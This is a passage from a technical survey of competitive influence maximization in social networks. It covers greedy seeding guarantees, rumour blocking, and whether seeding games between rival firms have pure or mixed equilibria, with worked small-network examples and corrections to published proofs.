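Several cascade models have this structure. If both products travel along the same live edges and each person takes the product of the nearest seed, then, leaving ties aside, a person's list is the set of nodes closer to them than any Blue seed is. Carnes and colleagues showed that greedy replies work in two models of this kind, and conjectured that they would still work if each edge had a separate strength for each product. The hardness proof of Borodin, Filmus and Oren also refutes that conjecture, as Borodin, Braverman and colleagues note. With separate strengths, Blue can convert someone on Red's only route to a person, and Red may need one seed to clear the route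 and another to reach the person along it.

The greedy algorithm also works in the OR model of Borodin, Filmus and Oren, where neither product can block the other, so Red's seeds don't affect which people Blue reaches. If a fair coin decides which product someone reached by both adopts, each person Red reaches is worth 1 to Red if Blue doesn't reach them and 1/2 if Blue does. Red then has the same problem as a single planner who gives people different weights. *On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, a version of Mossel and Roch's paper, covers this case because its theorem applies to any monotone, submodular function of the final set of adopters, not just their number.

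### When the newest adopters decide

Fotakis and colleagues found a threshold model in which the greedy algorithm still works even though the products block each other. This model combines linear switching with linear selection among the last step's adopters, as in K-LT. Lu and colleagues had proved the result a year earlier for rivals who never share a seed. Fotakis and colleagues also allow shared seeds, which they divide in proportion.

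Both proofs use live edges. Suppose v has not adopted yet, its earlier adopting neighbours have total weight x, and its newest adopting neighbours have total weight r for Red and b for Blue. Then v adopts now with probability (r + b)/(1 − x) and, if it does, picks Red with probability r/(r + b), so it adopts Red now with probability r/(1 − x). In the live-edge version, this is also the probability that v's edge comes from a new Red adopter, given that it does not come from an earlier adopter. The factor r + b cancels only because the selection rule ignores earlier adopters.

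When the rivals' seeds never overlap, Red wins v if the walk backwards from v along the live edges reaches a Red seed before a Blue one. So v's list consists of the nodes on that walk before the first Blue seed.

Shared seeds add a second source of randomness, which Fotakis and colleagues handle by coupling. They run several versions of the process with the same random draws, without changing the probabilities within any one version, and compare the versions node by node.

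The proof of monotonicity compares two runs with the same live edges and the same Blue seeds. In the larger run, Red has all its seeds from the smaller run and some more. Say Blue has one seed on node u, while Red has one there in the smaller run and three in the larger. Red should then win u with probability 1/2 in the smaller run and 3/4 in the larger. The proof uses one random number to decide the color of u in both runs. With probability 1/4 u is Blue in both, with probability 1/4 it is Blue in the smaller run and Red in the larger, and with probability 1/2 it is Red in both. Doing the same for every seeded node ensures that any seeded node that is Red in the smaller run is also Red in the larger one.

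The same holds at every later step. If a node turns Red in the smaller run, the neighbour at the other end of its live edge is Red in that run and therefore also in the larger one. The node has no other live edge through which Blue could reach it first, so it turns Red in the larger run too. The larger run therefore has at least as many Red adopters in every draw.

The proof of submodularity compares four runs, in which Red uses a seed allocation S, a larger allocation T, S plus an extra seed, and T plus the same extra seed. Suppose the extra seed goes on u, where Blue has one seed and Red has one under S and two under T. Red should then win u with probability 1/2 under S, 2/3 under either T or S plus the extra seed, and 3/4 under T plus the extra seed. A single random number again decides u's colour in all four runs.

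| Probability | S | T | S and extra seed | T and extra seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| 1/12 | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| 1/12 | Blue | Red | Blue | Red |
| 1/12 | Blue | Blue | Red | Red |
| 1/4 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

Two facts hold in every row. If u is Red under T with the extra seed, it is also Red under T alone or under S with the extra seed. If u is Red under S alone, it is also Red under both T alone and S with the extra seed. The construction works for any numbers of seeds, because Red's share of a node rises by less with each seed it adds. Both facts pass along live edges as before, since each node copies a single neighbour. The number of Red nodes under S alone plus the number under T with the extra seed therefore cannot exceed the number under T alone plus the number under S with the extra seed. So the extra seed adds no more Red nodes when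 it joins T than when it joins S.

Red can therefore use the greedy algorithm, estimating spread by simulation, to compute a reply within a factor 1 − 1/e − ε of the best one, for any ε > 0. The guarantee holds whatever seeds Blue has chosen. It also holds against any number of rivals, because a firm's chance of winning a node depends on how many seeds its rivals have there in total, not on which rival owns them.

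### Dropping one assumption at a time

Fotakis and colleagues also show that their assumptions are close to necessary.

The switching function must not be convex, even when there is no rival. For example, let f(x) = x² and let a node have two neighbours, each of weight 1/2. One adopting neighbour converts the node with probability 1/4 and two convert it with certainty, so the second seed adds three times as much to the probability as the first.

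The proof requires that influence not fade in the switching decision. Suppose two Blue neighbours have put a combined weight of 0.8 on a node that still has not adopted, so its threshold is above 0.8. One Blue neighbour's weight then drops by 0.05, just as Red neighbours with a weight of 0.05 each begin to influence the node. One Red neighbour only brings the total back to 0.8, which cannot convert the node. Two bring it to 0.85, which might. The first Red neighbour therefore has no effect without the second. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the model's motivation, because Lu and colleagues defend last-step selection with evidence that influence fades quickly. The proof assumes that old influence has no effect on which product people choose but keeps its full weight when they decide whether to adopt at all.

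Selection must also be nearly linear. Suppose a node has three in-neighbours of weight 1/3, one of them a Blue seed, and Red can seed the other two. With linear switching and the polarising Tullock function (s = 2), Red wins the node with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 if it seeds one neighbour and 4/5 if it seeds both, so the second seed adds more than the first. The same can happen with an equalising function. With s = 1/2, two possible Red neighbours of weight 0.49 and a Blue one of weight 0.02, Red's chance is about 0.42 with one neighbour and 0.875 with both. Polarising selection gives a local minority less than its proportional share, while equalising selection gives even a tiny Blue presence a disproportionately large share, which shrinks as Red adds neighbours.

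If selection takes earlier adopters into account, the second chances of the weight-proportional rule return, and both monotonicity and submodularity can fail.

### The concave conjecture

These counterexamples leave open the case of a switching function f that is concave but not linear, where each additional adopting neighbour matters less than the one before. Fotakis and colleagues conjecture that Red's spread is still monotone and submodular in this case if selection is linear and depends only on the newest adopters. Their main evidence is Mossel and Roch's theorem, which covers concave switching for a single product. The conjecture is also easy to check at one node whose neighbours all adopt at once. If the neighbours that adopt Red have total weight r and those that adopt Blue have total weight b, the node adopts Red with probability f(r + b) × r/(r + b), which is concave in r whenever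 f is concave.

The difficulty is that a neighbour's influence depends on when it adopts. With f(x) = √x and two neighbours of weight 1/4, the first to adopt converts the node with probability 0.5, and the second adds only about 0.21. A live edge has the same probability whatever the order, so the live-edge proof does not apply. Mossel and Roch's method also fails, because it rearranges the order in which neighbours adopt. With one product, the order does not affect who finally adopts, but with two it affects which product a person gets.

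The conjecture still appears to be open. *On the Submodularity of Diffusion Models* (2020) claims that a linear pattern is the only appropriate one that keeps competitive diffusion submodular. This claim would count against the conjecture if it rules out non-linear switching, but not if it concerns only selection, which Fotakis and colleagues already assume to be linear.

### Blocking a rival instead of winning people

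A public health agency facing a rumour may want as few people as possible to believe it, regardless of how many repeat the agency's correction. He et al. call this problem influence blocking maximisation. The agency knows the rumour's seeds and must choose the k seeds for the correction that most reduce the expected number of believers. He et al. use the separated-threshold model, with ties going to the rumour, and show that finding the best seeds is NP-hard.

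A model can have diminishing returns in a firm's own spread without having them in the damage that extra seeds do to a rival, or the reverse. *From Competition to Complementarity* (2015), which studies cascades, calls diminishing returns in a firm's own spread self-submodularity and those in damage to a rival cross-submodularity. Budak and colleagues, whose work He and colleagues discuss, found that blocking a rumour with a correction is not submodular in general under independent cascades. It is submodular if the correction always succeeds in passing along an edge, or if it has the same success probabilities as the rumour.

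He and colleagues argue that the threshold model needs no such restriction. In their live-edge version, each node keeps at most one edge for the rumour and, independently, at most one for the correction, so the rumour can reach a person by only one path. In their proof, a person counts as saved if the correction reaches somebody on that path before the rumour does. A single well-placed seed is enough, so each person has a fixed list of seeds, any one of which would save them, and submodularity follows.

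The proof has a gap, however, because it measures how quickly the correction travels without accounting for people on its route whom the rumour converts first. Suppose the correction can reach w only from a seed s through z, but the rumour reaches z first, through y. The rumour reaches w later by a separate route, and y cannot pass the correction to z. Seeding s alone saves nobody, because z already believes the rumour and does not pass on the correction. Seeding y alone saves y and z but not w. Seeding both saves all three, so s is worth more once y is a seed. All the weights in this example can be 0 or 1, with at most one incoming edge per product for each person, and on such networks the threshold and cascade models coincide. The proof works if people who believe the rumour still pass on the correction, but in the model as He and colleagues define it, the greedy algorithm has no general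 guarantee.

Greedy may still do well on real networks, but it is slow. It took He and colleagues more than eight hours on a network of 6,400 nodes. Their faster method, CLDAG, considers only a small neighbourhood around each person, removes the loops in it, and computes step by step the chance that the rumour arrives before the correction. It matched greedy's results on two test networks and ran about a hundred times faster. On a network of 1,000 mobile phone users with 50 rumour seeds, it stopped the rumour completely with 130 correction seeds. Seeding the best-connected people is often reasonable for a single planner, but here it had almost no effect because it ignored where the rumour started.

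Blocking a rumour takes many seeds, even when they are well chosen. On a collaboration network of about 15,000 physicists, ten well-connected rumour seeds would reach 213 people on average, and cutting that to about 21 took 199 correction seeds. Against 1,000 rumour seeds, 1,000 correction seeds reduced the number of believers by only 17 per cent.

### When the rival's seeds are unknown

Rivals rarely publish their seed lists, so Lin and Lui's *Analyzing competitive influence maximization problems with partial information* assumes that a firm can estimate the probability that each person is one of the rival's seeds. The firm then maximises its average spread over the rival's possible seed sets. The paper cautiously assumes that if both firms pick the same person, the rival wins that person.

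The greedy guarantee still holds, because if spread is monotone and submodular against every fixed set of rival seeds, its average over those sets is too. Lin and Lui work with cascade models, but the averaging argument also applies to the threshold model of Fotakis and colleagues. A firm can therefore also compute a good reply to a rival who chooses seeds at random, as in a mixed equilibrium.

The extra uncertainty could still make simulation slow, so Lin and Lui work backwards from potential customers. They had developed this method for known rival seeds in *Algorithmic Design for Competitive Influence Maximization Problems* (2014). It picks a person at random and searches back along randomly chosen live edges. The search stops once it meets a rival seed and has checked everyone at the same distance, since a seed farther away could not win that person. With unknown seeds, each search also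 draws a fresh set of rival seeds. A candidate seed set's score is its probability of winning the person, and its average score multiplied by the number of people in the network estimates its spread. The greedy algorithm then picks seeds using thousands of these samples, without simulating the whole network again for each candidate.

When the rival's seeds were known, this method ran up to 10,000 times faster than earlier greedy methods and found comparable seeds. The fastest runs used ε = 0.5, which guarantees only about 13 per cent of the best spread, so the evidence that these seeds are good comes from the comparison with greedy methods rather than from the theorem. When the rival's seeds were unknown, using the probabilities gave a larger expected spread than guessing one set of rival seeds and replying to it.

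## When a stable pair of seed sets exists

A firm that can compute a good reply may still never settle on its seeds, because each firm's best reply may give the other a reason to change its seeds. Some seeding games therefore have no pure Nash equilibrium, even on a network of three people.

### Three people in a line

In an example from Tzoumas and colleagues, node n1 influences n2, and n2 influences n3. Both edges have weight 1 and every threshold is 1, so n2 copies n1 and n3 copies n2, unless the node that would copy already has a product. Red and Blue have one seed each, and Red wins every tie.

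If Red seeds n1 and Blue seeds n2, Blue's seed stops Red from spreading down the line, so Red keeps only n1 and Blue wins n2 and n3. If Blue seeds n3 instead, Red also wins n2 and Blue keeps only n3. If both firms seed the same node, Red wins that node and every node after it. The table gives all nine outcomes, with Red's spread first.

| | Blue: n1 | Blue: n2 | Blue: n3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: n1 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
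| Red: n2 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Red: n3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of seeds is stable. If Red and Blue choose the same node, Blue gets nothing and would get at least 1 by moving to any other node. Red's best reply is n2 when Blue is on n2 and n1 otherwise, so the only pair of different nodes from which Red would not move is Red on n1 and Blue on n3. But Blue then gains by moving to n2.

If the firms take turns making best replies, they can cycle. For example, if Red starts on n1 and Blue on n2, Red moves to n2 and takes the node. Blue then moves to n3, Red returns to n1, and Blue returns to n2.

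The result in this example depends on the tie-breaking rule. If a fair coin decided who won a shared seed, both firms could stay on n2, where each would expect 1 and could get no more elsewhere. But Tzoumas and colleagues report that they can construct similar examples for any tie-breaking rule, including random ones. They also found games without a pure equilibrium on longer lines, cycles, cliques and some trees, and with more seeds.

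### The mixed equilibrium

The three-node line does have an equilibrium if the firms may randomise. Red never uses n3 in it, because choosing n1 or n2 with equal probability gives Red more on average whatever Blue does. Suppose Red seeds n1 with probability p and n2 otherwise. Blue then expects 1 − p from n1, 2p from n2 and 1 from n3. If p were zero, Blue would avoid n2 and Red would do better on n1, so p must be positive. This makes n1 worse for Blue than n3, so Blue seeds n2 with probability q and n3 otherwise.

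Red expects q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q from n1 and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from n2. Red is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 1/2. Blue is willing to randomise only if 2p = 1, so p = 1/2. Each of the four outcomes in the cycle of best replies therefore has probability 1/4, and the expected spread is 1.5 for Red and 1 for Blue.

Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in every seeding game, and the three-node line shows why randomising helps. Red's best reply switches from n1 to n2 as q rises past 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mixture of n1 and n2 is a best reply, so the graph of Red's best replies is an unbroken line. The same is true of Blue's, so the two lines must cross when plotted together, and any crossing is an equilibrium.

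A mixed equilibrium is stable only until the firms see the result, because in each of the four outcomes one firm would have done better with a different seed. That firm can't switch if it had to commit its whole budget at once, but it will want to if it can still move its seeds.

The game isn't zero-sum, because the total spread depends on the seeds. The total is 1 if both firms choose n3 and 3 if Red chooses n1. If Red moves from n2 to n1 while Blue is on n3, Red gains a person and Blue loses nobody. In a zero-sum game, or one with a constant total, a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and linear programming can find an equilibrium from the payoff table. Seeding games generally have neither property. Their equilibria can also reach fewer people than possible. In the mixed equilibrium here, the firms win a combined 2.5 people on average, although all three could have adopted.

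### How hard it is to tell

If each firm has a small, fixed number of seeds, a computer can decide whether a pure equilibrium exists by trying every pair of seed sets. With one seed each on 1,000 nodes, there are a million pairs. But the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of seeds, and Tzoumas and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-hard when thresholds are fixed and ties follow the reputation ordering. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it on every network unless P = NP.

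Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true by some assignment to its variables. The networks it produces have no directed cycles, and their diffusion depth, the most steps the spread can take for any choice of seeds, is only 3. The problem is therefore hard even without feedback loops or long cascades. Its difficulty at depths 1 and 2 was still unknown when the paper appeared.

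Tzoumas and colleagues also give an upper limit on the problem's difficulty by showing that it belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all others, something holds?" Here, the choice is a pair of seed sets, which is a pure equilibrium if neither firm gains by switching to any alternative seed set. Even a correct pair is not easy to verify, because that means ruling out a huge number of alternatives. Proving that no equilibrium exists seems to require a profitable change for every pair, so nobody has shown that the problem belongs to co-NP itself. The paper also leaves open whether the problem is as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

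The competitive diffusion game is a simpler related model in which each player has one seed. Etesami and Başar (2014) show in *Complexity of Equilibrium in Diffusion Games on Social Networks* that deciding whether this game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard on general networks.

### Why the degree distribution is not enough

The general question is hard, so an easily measured network feature that answered it would be useful. An obvious candidate is the degree distribution, which records how many people have each number of incoming and outgoing edges. In many social networks, this distribution roughly follows a power law, with a few very well-connected people and many poorly connected ones.

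Tzoumas and colleagues show that this information isn't enough. They consider improvement paths, which are sequences of moves in which one firm at a time gains by changing its seeds. If every improvement path is finite, the game has a pure equilibrium, because a path can end only where no firm can gain by changing its seeds. The circle of moves on the three-node line is an infinite path.

Their theorem applies to any network and any list of improving moves on a payoff table with three or more seed sets per firm. The list only has to be consistent, so a firm can't gain both by switching from A to B and by switching back against the same rival choice. For large networks, there is then another network with the same number of nodes and almost the same degree distribution on which the game contains exactly those moves. An improvement path that starts outside the selected seed sets eventually reaches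 them unless it enters a cycle first.

A network with power-law degrees can have the same cycle of best responses as the three-node line, while another with nearly the same degrees has no cycle. The theorem doesn't show how common either kind of network is. Power-law networks might usually have pure equilibria, but something other than their degrees would have to explain it.

### Ordinal potentials

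One way to prove that a pure equilibrium exists is to find a generalized ordinal potential, a function that assigns a number to every pair of seed sets and rises whenever a firm gains by changing its own seeds. There are finitely many pairs, so the number can't rise forever, and firms that keep making such changes must eventually reach a pure equilibrium. The three-node line has no such potential, because the number would have to rise at each of the four moves in the cycle and still return to its starting value.

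Tzoumas and colleagues look for potentials by comparing ideal spreads. A seed set's ideal spread is everyone it would win if the rival were absent. On the three-node line, the ideal spreads of n1, n2 and n3 have sizes 3, 2 and 1.

If Red wins shared seeds, no potential function can exist when two different seed sets each lie inside the other's ideal spread. Under the threshold rule, the two sets then have the same ideal spread, since each reaches everyone the other reaches. Suppose both firms choose the first set. Red takes all the seeds and Blue gets nothing, so Blue moves to the second set. Blue now holds at least one person Red would have won alone, so Red gains by copying Blue and winning everyone the set reaches. Blue then returns to the first set, Red follows, and the same moves repeat indefinitely.

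The smallest example with no stable pair is two friends, each of whom can persuade the other. Each firm wins one person if they choose different friends, but Red wins both if they choose the same one. Red wants to match Blue's choice and Blue wants to differ from Red's, so one of them always gains by switching, as in the game of matching pennies.

The paper's second condition also rules out a potential when two different seed sets have ideal spreads of equal size and one set lies inside the other's ideal spread. In threshold models this is the same as the first condition, because one ideal spread then contains the other, and two spreads of equal size must be identical if one contains the other.

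These conditions are very restrictive in friendship networks. If each firm has one seed and every edge is strong enough to convert a person by itself, a potential exists only if the network has no directed cycles, so a single pair of friends who can persuade each other rules it out. The absence of cycles isn't sufficient, because the three-node line has no cycles and still has no potential.

A game without a potential may still have a pure equilibrium. One example is a network with the pair of friends and two separate hubs, where each hub has ten followers who copy it. If Red seeds one hub and Blue the other, each wins 11 people and neither can do better. The game still has no potential, because firms that start on the pair of friends and make only small improvements can chase each other between the two friends forever.

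### When one seed set is much better than the next

Tzoumas and colleagues' sufficient condition for a potential is that the ideal spreads differ greatly in size. In its simplest form, each available seed set, ranked by ideal spread, has at most half the ideal spread of the one before it. The reason is easiest to see when a single contact can convert anyone, so that everybody Red loses goes to Blue. The firm with the larger set then keeps at least half of that set's ideal spread. A smaller set could not win it more than that, so the firm has no reason to switch to one. The exception is Blue, which may have reason to switch when Red has chosen the same set.

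We can test the condition on a line of twelve nodes where each node copies the one before it and the firms can seed only node 1, 7 or 10. The ideal spreads are 12, 6 and 3. If Red seeds node 1 and Blue seeds node 7, each wins six nodes, and the pair is stable because neither firm can win more by moving. Red would still win only six by moving to node 7, and three by moving to node 10. Blue would win three by moving to node 10 and none by moving to node 1.

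If node 6 replaces node 7, none of the nine pairs is stable any more. Node 6 has an ideal spread of 7, just over half of the 12 people. Blue wins 7 people there and leaves Red with 5, so Red gains by copying Blue. Blue then moves to node 1 for 5 people, Red follows and takes all 12, and Blue returns to node 6.

The halving rule can hold for a short list of candidates, but not when firms can seed anyone in a network of ordinary size, because any two people who influence nobody both have an ideal spread of 1. Tzoumas and colleagues therefore relax the rule where ideal spreads don't overlap. They show that if each firm has one seed and any single edge can convert a person, a potential exists on every full and complete tree with at least two branches at each internal node. On a tree of seven people where influence runs down from the root, Red can seed the root and Blue one of its two children,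 for spreads of 4 and 3. Red would win only 3 by copying Blue. The three-node line has only one branch at each node, so Blue can take more than half of what Red would win alone from the top.

The published theorem also loosens the halving rule for general networks, but that version can't be correct as printed. It requires the smaller ideal spread to be at most half the sum of the larger ideal spread and the number of people a firm never gets a chance to win because the rival holds somebody on the way. On the three-node line, Blue's seed on n2 cuts Red off from n3, so that number is 1. The condition then holds both for n1 and n2, where it is 2 ≤ (3 + 1)/2, and for n2 and n3, where it is 1 ≤ 2/2. The theorem would therefore guarantee a pure equilibrium here, but the paper gives this as an example of a game without one.

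### Pairs that are almost stable

A firm may not bother to move its seeds for a few extra adopters. In an approximate equilibrium with error ε, neither firm can gain more than ε adopters by moving its seeds while its rival's stay the same. Tzoumas and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist for certain values of ε, again assuming fixed thresholds and ties that go to Red.

At diffusion depth 1, the spread stops after one step, so the only people Blue can reach before Red does are Blue's own seeds. Each firm has k seeds, so the error, the amount by which Red's actual spread falls short of its ideal spread, is at most k. If a change of seeds gains Red more than k people, it must also increase Red's ideal spread.

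A similar argument works for Blue after subtracting the people it loses in ties and those it can't win because Red has taken a seed whose influence Blue needed. Tzoumas and colleagues combine the two firms' figures into one number, giving Red's ideal spread so much weight that any increase in it outweighs any loss in Blue's figure. The combined number rises whenever a firm changes its seeds and gains more than k people, so such moves must eventually stop.

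If each firm has ten seeds in a network of 10,000 people, there is a pair of seed sets from which neither firm can gain more than 0.1 per cent of the network by changing its seeds. The bound is exact in the example of the two friends, where k = 1. One firm can always gain exactly one person there, so no pair of seed sets has an error below 1.

For a fixed k, firms can also find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, because the combined number is at most proportional to n² and each move raises it by at least 1. Tzoumas and colleagues state the result without restricting k, but they count only the moves, not the time needed to find each one. When k grows with the network, finding a seed set within k people of the best is NP-hard even for a single planner, so the general claim is false unless P = NP.

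At greater depths, a firm that loses people early can also lose everyone further along, and the guarantee depends on how much the rival's interference varies from one seed set to another. Tzoumas and colleagues measure this variation with the diffusion collision factor, which compares two seed sets for Red while Blue's seeds stay fixed. The factor is the number of people in the first set's ideal spread that Red loses because Blue is present, minus the corresponding number for the second set. Blue's factor is defined the same way but leaves out people lost in ties. An approximate equilibrium must exist when the allowed error equals the largest factor over all comparisons for both firms.

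On the three-node line with Blue on n2, Red loses two people if it starts from n1 and none if it copies Blue, so the factor is 2. No other comparison gives a larger factor, so by the theorem there is a pair with an error of at most 2. The pair with Red on n1 and Blue on n2 is slightly better than this bound, since Red can gain only one person by moving and Blue can gain none.

On a line of n nodes, the same comparison gives a factor of n − 1. A firm with one seed there always wins at least one person unless it loses its seed in a tie, so a factor that large guarantees almost nothing. Tzoumas and colleagues say that both bounds are tight in the worst case, and they call for measurements of diffusion depth and collision factors in real networks. Without those measurements, it is hard to know whether the second guarantee is ever useful in practice.

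### Opinions that average out

In threshold models, a well-placed seed can cut a rival off from everyone beyond it. Johnson, George and D'Souza (2016), in *Strategic Seeding of Rival Opinions*, study a process in which everyone stays open to rivals, because at each step people replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. Each person's opinion of each player is a number between 0 and 1. A seed starts with an opinion of 1 for the player who chose it, players who choose the same seed split the 1 equally, and everyone else starts with the same tiny opinion of every player. A player's payoff is its average share of people's opinions after T steps. The shares add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

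A pure equilibrium always exists if the process runs long enough for everyone to agree. Johnson and colleagues assume a network in which everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others. The final common opinion is then a weighted sum of the initial ones, and each person's weight depends only on the network. Only the total weight of a player's seeds matters, so players no longer need to trade support in one part of the network against support in another.

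Suppose two players have one seed each and three people have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If both players seed the first person, each gets half of the final opinion. A player who moved to the second person would contribute 0.3 against the rival's 0.5 and get only 0.375, because the player would swap a heavier person for a lighter one and the rival would no longer have to share the first person's weight. To prove the general case, Johnson and colleagues assign the heaviest people to the player with the most seeds, then let the others choose best replies in order of budget. They argue that the players who chose earlier still have no reason to move.

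If the process stops before agreement, a pure equilibrium may not exist. In the smallest version of Johnson and colleagues' counterexample, five central people form a ring in which each influences the next. Each central person also has two followers, one of whom influences that person back. Two players have one seed each, and the process stops after one step. Each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and the average opinion of those who influence them.

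A constant total of opinion doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium. If the players' seeds are far enough apart on the ring, each player has half of the total, or 7.5 of the 15 people. If Red seeds the central person just after Blue's, Red keeps two thirds of that person's opinion and all of the next central person's. Ignoring the tiny starting opinions, Red then holds about 7.67 and Blue about 7.33. Blue can then move just after Red, and so on round the ring. Either player can always get more than half by moving, but they can't both have more than half at once, so no pair of choices is stable.

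The guarantee at consensus may be of limited use, because networks with tight communities take longer to reach consensus. Johnson and colleagues warn that campaigns on such networks may end well before consensus, and that the best seeds for a short campaign can differ from those for a long one.

### Random thresholds

Random thresholds don't guarantee a pure equilibrium either. In *Price of Anarchy for the N-Player Competitive Cascade Game*, He and Kempe say their game may not have one, citing Tzoumas and colleagues. He and Kempe's game has random adoption and divides shared seeds in proportion to the seeds placed. The example on the three-node line has fixed thresholds and gives every shared seed to Red. With one seed each and a proportional split, that line has a pure equilibrium, as it does with the fair coin.

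Adding a fourth node removes the stable pair. Each node after the first has one in-neighbour, with weight 1, so it copies that neighbour whatever its threshold. The table gives a firm's expected spread for each combination of its own seed and its rival's. If both firms choose the same node, a fair coin decides which firm gets it.

| Own seed | Rival on 1 | Rival on 2 | Rival on 3 | Rival on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
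| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reply to node 1 is node 2, the best reply to node 2 is node 3, and the best reply to node 3 or node 4 is node 1, so no two choices are best replies to each other. In a mixed equilibrium, each firm seeds nodes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 and expects a spread of 1.6.

This example works in several of the random models. It applies under the weight-proportional and separated-threshold rules with a fair coin for shared seeds, and in the model of Fotakis and colleagues. It also applies in the switching-selection model with any switching and selection functions, as long as the update schedule lets the spread reach the end of the line. In Fotakis and colleagues' model, diminishing returns make good replies easy to compute, but the firms can still reply to each other forever.

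Unequal budgets can also remove pure equilibria, even when the total spread hardly depends on where the seeds go. Goyal and colleagues describe a network of identical groups, each with a few influential people who all influence the same N others. Suppose each group has three influential people, Red has two seeds and Blue has one. Everyone updates once, switching is linear, and selection is polarising, with s = 2 in the Tullock function. Each seed placed on an influential person then adds N/3 adopters on average, whichever group that person is in.

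If the firms use different groups, Red expects 2N/3 adopters and Blue N/3, ignoring the seeds themselves. If Red puts both seeds in Blue's group, all N people there adopt, and Red wins each with probability 4/5. Red therefore prefers to join Blue, but this cuts Blue's expected spread to N/5, so Blue prefers to leave. If Red splits its seeds between Blue's group and another, it expects only 2N/3, so it still prefers to put both with Blue. No pure equilibrium exists in this case, but the same network has pure equilibria when switching is concave and there are enough groups, whatever the selection function.

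In *Asymmetric Weighted Cascade Model for Competitive Influence Maximization*, Gunda and Mehta (2024) also report that pure equilibria are not guaranteed when firms differ in budget and product quality. In their cascade model, people keep getting new chances to adopt, so everyone in a connected network eventually does. The total number of adopters is therefore constant, but as in the averaging game, this does not guarantee a pure equilibrium.

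Tzoumas and colleagues' hardness proof and approximation guarantees don't automatically carry over to random thresholds. Both are based on counting the people each seed set is certain to win, but with random thresholds the payoffs are averages that are themselves hard to compute exactly.

He and Kempe avoid the question of existence by studying coarse equilibria, which include all pure and mixed Nash equilibria. In a coarse equilibrium, a joint lottery picks seeds for all the firms, and no firm could raise its average spread by committing to a fixed set of seeds before the draw. Every seeding game has a mixed equilibrium and therefore a coarse one, so any bound on the spread lost at coarse equilibria applies even when no pair of seed sets is stable.

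## Which networks have an equilibrium when each rival has one seed

*A Note on Competitive Diffusion Through Social Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) studies a seeding game simple enough to show how the shape of the network affects stability. Friendships run both ways, each player seeds one node in its own colour, and a node adopts a colour as soon as one of its neighbours has. If two colours reach a node at the same step, or two players seed the same node, it turns grey, adopting nothing and passing nothing on. A player's payoff is the number of nodes that end up in its colour.

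This is the fixed-threshold model in which a person with d friends gives each friend a weight of 1/d and has a threshold of 1/d. One adopting friend is then enough, so a lower threshold would change nothing. It adds a tie rule that treats the players alike without using chance. Three people in a line then have an equilibrium in which one player seeds the middle person and wins two people, the other seeds an end and wins one, and neither can do better by changing seeds.

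### What grey nodes do

Etesami and Başar prove that a node closer to one seed than to the other always takes the closer seed's colour. A node at equal distance from both may turn grey, take one player's colour, or stay uncoloured because grey nodes block both colours from reaching it.

Five people are enough for the last case. Red seeds a and Blue seeds b. a and b are friends, and u is a friend of both. x is a friend of a, and v is a friend of x and u. At step 1, u turns grey and x turns Red. At step 2, v is two links from both seeds but turns Red because x is v's only coloured friend. Red wins three people and Blue wins one, because u turned grey and blocked Blue's only short route to v.

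### The diameter claim and its correction

The diameter of a network is the largest distance between any two of its nodes. Alon and colleagues claimed that the game has an equilibrium on every network of diameter at most two, for any number of players. They argued that this was a mild restriction, since social networks have small diameters and almost all large random networks with a fixed chance of a link between each pair of nodes have diameter two.

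Their proof assumed that, on such a network, players win only their seeds and some of the seeds' neighbours. It used a potential equal to n times the number of people within one link of a seed (including the seeds themselves), plus the number of adjacent pairs of seeds, where n is the number of players. If the assumption holds, a player who gains by moving either brings more people within one link of a seed or keeps that number the same and moves next to another player. The potential rises in both cases, so the moves must end at an equilibrium.

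The five-person network has diameter two and violates the assumption, because Red wins v at the second step. The potential also fails. If Red moves from x to a while Blue stays on b, Red's payoff rises from 2 to 3, but the potential falls from 10 to 9. This network still has an equilibrium, with the players on a and u. *A comment on pure-strategy Nash equilibria in competitive diffusion games* (Takehara, Hachimori and Shigeno, 2012) gives a nine-node network of diameter two that has no equilibrium, even with only two players.

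In an *Erratum*, Alon and colleagues accepted the counterexample and offered two repairs. The first lets grey nodes turn their neighbours grey, which makes the original theorem true. The second keeps the rules but requires the network to still have diameter at most two after any n − 1 nodes and all their neighbours are deleted. This is meant to ensure that every colour reaches each node that is two links from all the seeds, so that nobody wins it.

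As printed, the second condition doesn't quite achieve this. The five-person network satisfies it, yet Red still wins v, because the condition is too weak when the seeds are adjacent. The same note's calculation for random networks uses a stronger property that does work: any two people have a common friend who is not a friend of any of n − 1 others. Dense random networks have this property with high probability, so the claim about almost all networks still holds for a fixed number of players. But in a network of a million people with two players, the calculation requires people to have about 10,000 friends on average, far more than in most social networks.

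Grey nodes also distinguish this game from the discrete Voronoi game, in which players share equally any node that is equally close to their seeds. Enomoto, Hachimori and colleagues (2015), in *Pure-strategy Nash equilibria on competitive diffusion games*, show that the Voronoi game has an equilibrium for two players on every network of diameter two. Both players choose the person with the most friends, and each takes half the network. A player who moved would gain only by choosing someone with more friends. With three players on a ring of four people, however, only the game with grey nodes has an equilibrium.

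### The smallest unstable networks

Alon and colleagues gave a network of diameter three, with 156 nodes, on which two players have no equilibrium. Bulteau, Froese and Talmon (2014), in *Multi-Player Diffusion Games on Graph Classes*, found by computer search that two players have an equilibrium on every network of up to seven nodes, but that at least one network of eight nodes has none.

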